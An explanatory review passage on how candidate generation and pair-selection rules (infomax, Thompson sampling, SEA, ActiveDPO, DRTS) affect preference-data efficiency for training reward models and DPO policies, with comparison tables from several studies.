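Two of the models give C a 98% chance of beating D, and the other two give it 2%. Infomax therefore selects C and D for the rater to compare, although every model ranks both below A and B. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, because every model ranks one of them first.

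In the experiment, infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept seeking information whether or not that information helped find good answers. Double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth as many comparisons to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000.

The simulated rater was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro, and it matched 75.5% of human choices in the helpfulness test data. It sampled each choice from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. If given the same pair again, it would have repeated its label about 62% of the time, the same rate as for a pair on which raters split 74 to 26. The agent's reward model also assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so the simulation omits any ways people depart from it.

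The tenfold saving came entirely from better choices among one model's samples, so it is no evidence for or against a more varied pool.

Every rule's performance levelled off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the capacity of the reward model, which is roughly how much the small networks can learn from feedback. The fixed generator must also set a ceiling, because even a perfect reward model could return only the best of 100 Gemini Nano samples, but this is an inference and not a finding of the paper. Letting the simulated rater pick the best of the 100 would show where that ceiling lies and how much of the shortfall is due to the reward model.

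### Candidates from a policy that keeps changing

A later experiment supports the inference about the ceiling. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, rebuilt the agent with a one-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts. The agent stopped improving once its reward model had converged, which they attribute to the fixed policy. Their method, SEA, draws candidates from the latest policy and keeps training that policy on the comparisons.

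SEA picks the first answer by Thompson sampling. How it picks the second depends on who is rating. Users of a live product should see two good answers, so SEA uses Thompson sampling again. Paid annotators can safely read a poor answer, so for them SEA picks the candidate whose comparison with the first answer has the most uncertain outcome.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions and a third rule based only on uncertainty. The version for live users showed the best answers during training, but the other two rules improved the final policy faster. This is probably because the policy learns little from two answers of similarly high quality.

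Across models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, SEA needed two to five times fewer comparisons than passive online training. It also beat XPO, whose optimism bonus helped a little at the smallest size but not at the larger ones. Models again judged the comparisons in place of people. Most runs used a reward model, and one set used GPT-4o mini.

SEA also changes its generator slightly by training the policy on choices made by randomly drawn members of the ensemble as well as the rater's choices. This encourages the policy to write answers that at least one plausible reward model rates highly. The change improved results, but it also added training data without asking the rater, so the gain may not come from more useful candidates.

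Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, also generate new pairs from the latest model in every round, on the grounds that old answers don't keep up as the model improves. Their rule selects prompts as well as answers. It treats the policy's own DPO reward as the reward model and calculates the gradient of that reward for each answer, which is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise it. If g is the difference between the two gradients in a pair, the pair's score is

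√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g),

where V is a sum over the pairs already selected. This is RepExp's novelty score with gradients in place of hidden states, so it favours pairs unlike the earlier ones.

To keep the computation manageable, Lin and colleagues calculate gradients only for a small set of added weights and compress each gradient to, for example, 8,192 numbers. They also rescale every gradient to length 1, because longer answers have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short ones. They report better results than earlier selection methods on several models and datasets. Their supporting theorem covers very wide, fully connected networks, and they argue that its conclusion extends to transformers.

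Two identical answers score zero under this rule, but two paraphrases may not, because changing the wording also changes the gradient. Using the rule to choose among prompts could also give the least feedback to the prompts on which the policy has collapsed furthest, since pairs of nearly identical answers tend to score low.

Asghari and colleagues also sample their sixteen candidates from the current policy. They project that one million comparisons would be as useful as one billion offline ones, but they extrapolate this from runs with at most 200,000 comparisons. The projection can hold only if the policy keeps producing pairs worth comparing as training narrows its range of answers.

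### Thirty models in one pool

Melikidze and colleagues went furthest in adding models to vary the generator. They used 30 models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, and each answered about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimated the reward of every answer, with upper and lower bounds. A large Qwen model then scored answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average won.

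The experiment compared nine ways of choosing a pair:

- Random selection takes any two answers.
- The UltraFeedback rule, named after a dataset from 2024, has the rater score four random answers and pairs the best with one of the others.
- MaxMin has the rater score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst.
- DeltaQwen always pairs an answer from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B and assumes that the larger model wins, so it needs no rater.
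- Infomax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.
- Double Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each answer from between its bounds and takes the highest, then does the same again for the second answer.
- MaxMinLCB takes the answer with the best worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with its most dangerous opponent.
- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest answer in one random draw and the lowest in another.
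- DeltaUCB takes the pair with the highest win probability that the bounds allow.

The last two are new. They aim for a large difference in quality between the answers in a pair, because earlier work found that this difference matters more to training than how good either answer is.

Melikidze and colleagues used each set of comparisons both to train Tülu 3 8B with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the rater's average scores for the preferred and rejected answers, followed by the gains in percentage points. The DPO gain is an average over four benchmarks. The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points for DPO and 2 points for the reward model as noise.

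| Rule | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gain from DPO | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.75 | 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
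| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

DPO raised scores by 11 to 14 points with the four rules that had a gap of more than 1.5 between preferred and rejected answers, and by less than 5 points with each of the others. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of this. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 8.3 points with DRTS and 3.6 with random selection. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons from DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than models trained on 60,000 random ones.

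Double Thompson sampling, the best rule in the 2024 experiment, did worse than random selection here. It found excellent answers but paired them with others almost as good, which fits what Liu and colleagues observed in SEA. In the 2024 experiment, the comparisons trained only a reward model, which was used to pick the best of 100 samples. Comparing the leading candidates helps a reward model do that, but it is less useful for a policy that learns from the contrast within each pair.

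The advantage of a large quality gap also depends on the training method. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, training on random pairs gained 16.6 points and training on DRTS pairs gained 18.1. That difference is no larger than the standard deviation between SimPO runs that differ only in their random seed.

### Different ideas or different quality

Melikidze and colleagues then used DRTS on smaller pools. The table gives the gains from DPO in percentage points.

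| Pool | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 models | 6.0 | 1.9 | 12.9 | 24.0 | 11.2 |
| 15 largest | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| 15 smallest | 5.0 | 3.6 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 7.3 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 7.0 | 2.5 | 11.4 | 15.2 | 9.0 |

They conclude that diversity matters more than pool size, and that ten models can compete with all 30. The ten fall 2.2 points short on average, which is well above the noise threshold, but without AlpacaEval 2 the two pools are level at about 7 points.

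"Diversity" in this test means a range of model sizes, which mainly provides a range of quality. The number of developers can't explain the poor result of the 15 largest models, since they come from eight developers and the 15 smallest come from seven. The large models might still share more of their ideas, since small models generally gave more distinct answers on NoveltyBench. But DeltaQwen gained the most from DPO with only two models from one family, and that gain is hard to explain by the variety of their ideas.

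DeltaQwen uses no raters, which also shows how little of this gain depends on people's preferences. If one answer has a 95% chance of winning, the result provides at most 0.29 bits of information, compared with 1 bit when both answers are equally likely to win. Pairing a strong answer with a broken one can teach a policy to avoid broken answers, but it can't show which of two good ideas people prefer.

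The results for reward models are more consistent with a benefit from variety. DeltaQwen's comparisons produced by far the worst reward model, while random pairs produced a fairly good one. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the lack of diversity in DeltaQwen's pairs. It may also be because the preferred answer in those pairs always comes from the same model, so a reward model can learn to detect that model's style instead of the answer's quality. Testing whether variety in ideas matters would require pools with the same range of quality but different numbers of modes.

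### Asking for answers with different values

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, varied what the candidates express rather than how good they are. In their example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, collecting more comparisons won't show who prefers it.

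To find out how much people differ, they surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. One was the usual answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had curated the other three, one from each end of a scale of values and a balanced one between them. Their two main scales, taken from the World Values Survey, run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

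People's choices varied widely in every country. The English answers of 21 language models fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side, which covers only 41% of the people's scores. This comparison probably somewhat overstates how hard people are to satisfy, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the usual Llama answer.

Zhang and colleagues then compared two ways of producing a set of four candidates. One samples four answers independently at temperature 1. The other asks the model for four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single reply, without naming any values. A model judge checked whether each set contained at least one answer of a given kind. The table averages the results over the models.

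| Share of sets with at least one | Traditional answer | Survival answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent samples | 15% | 30% |
| One request for four different answers | 60% | 53% |

Under independent sampling, only about one set in seven included a traditional answer for someone who prefers them to choose. Raising that share to 60% would take about 23 independent samples per prompt if traditional answers were equally likely for every prompt, and more if they weren't. Changing the temperature between 0, 0.5 and 1 had no consistent effect.

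The training test comes closest to showing that varied candidates make labels more useful. Zhang and colleagues tried to move models towards each of the four values with prompt steering, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. All four methods worked poorly with independent samples and with the original answers in PRISM, the collection used in the Olmo study, even though 21 models had written the PRISM answers. They worked substantially better with the sets that one model had written on request.

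The result shows that adding models is a poor substitute for asking for variety, which fits the earlier finding that different models often give the same answers. But the prompt asked the model to vary the values in its answers, and success meant expressing a chosen value more strongly than the original model did. The result doesn't show that the same request would bring out new plots or proof strategies, or that the trained models gave better answers overall.

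Zhang and colleagues generated candidates this way to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) compares this dataset with PRISM. In Community Alignment, people mark only the best of four answers, so the other three aren't ranked. In PRISM, they rate every answer from 1 to 100, which also records how strong a preference is. But after the first exchange in a PRISM conversation, all further candidates come from the model whose answer was rated highest, so the later comparisons lack the variety of the 21 models.

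### Changing the pool and the rule separately

None of the studies covered here varies the generator and the selection rule independently with people as raters. Zhang and colleagues changed the generator but didn't test selection rules. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares selection methods on one fixed pool of pairs. Melikidze and colleagues come closest. They tested nine rules on the full pool, but they compared four pools using only one rule, DRTS, and a model did the rating.

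The missing combinations matter because a rule that works on one pool may fail on another. In SEA, where all candidates came from one policy, choosing candidates only for uncertainty trained a better policy than double Thompson sampling. In the pool of 30 models, infomax was among the least useful rules for DPO. With IPO, another training method, infomax reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 75.8% to 0.1%. The studies also differ in their tasks, raters and exact formulas, so the pool may not be the only cause of the different results.

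### The cost of unusual candidates

Infomax seems to have failed on the large pool because it favored answers from unreliable models. The strongest models almost always scored well, so the ensemble's uncertainty about their answers was low. Small, older models sometimes wrote a good answer and often a bad one, and infomax kept choosing their answers because the quality was hard to predict. High uncertainty of this kind can come from either a promising new idea or an unreliable model.

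These labels trained a reward model about as well as random pairs did, but they were poorly suited to DPO because even the preferred answers averaged only 3.67 out of 5. A project that trains a separate reward model can therefore use odder candidates than one that trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

Odd candidates also expose the reward model's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues argue that a learned reward model may be inaccurate on answers the reference policy rarely gives, because its training data contains few of them. This is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing reward-model scores with people's judgements on common and rare answers separately. Melikidze and colleagues report a related problem with a reward model that scored 83.9% on a standard benchmark, compared with 74.4% for the Qwen model they used as the rater. In early experiments, the reward model's labels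 still produced significantly worse policies.

Such errors do more damage when the policy also learns from answers that nobody has rated. In the online algorithm of Asghari and colleagues, the policy trains on the rated pair and on the two candidates with the highest and lowest predicted rewards among the sixteen. It then trains on the candidates with the highest and lowest predicted rewards for another 64 prompts, without any ratings.

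Suppose all sixteen answers are equally good, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 for fifteen of them and 1.5 for the unusual one. The unusual answer then gets the highest score about 36% of the time, rather than the 6% expected with equal errors, and the lowest score equally often. Training would raise or lower its probability even though it is as good as the others. A rater's comparison could correct the error, so uncertainty is a sensible reason to ask raters about an unusual answer.

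The policy may also learn little from an answer it would almost never write. DPO optimizes only the odds between the two answers, so the policy can fit a rater's choice by making the rejected answer much less likely while leaving the preferred answer as rare as before.

Tülu 3 8B was not in the 30-model pool but gained from training on its answers, which shows that a policy can learn from answers it didn't write. But those gains came mostly from pairs with a weak rejected answer, so the policy may have learned more about what to avoid than about new things to write. Answers that the policy writes under a changed prompt are probably easier for it to learn than another model's answers, because it can already produce them.
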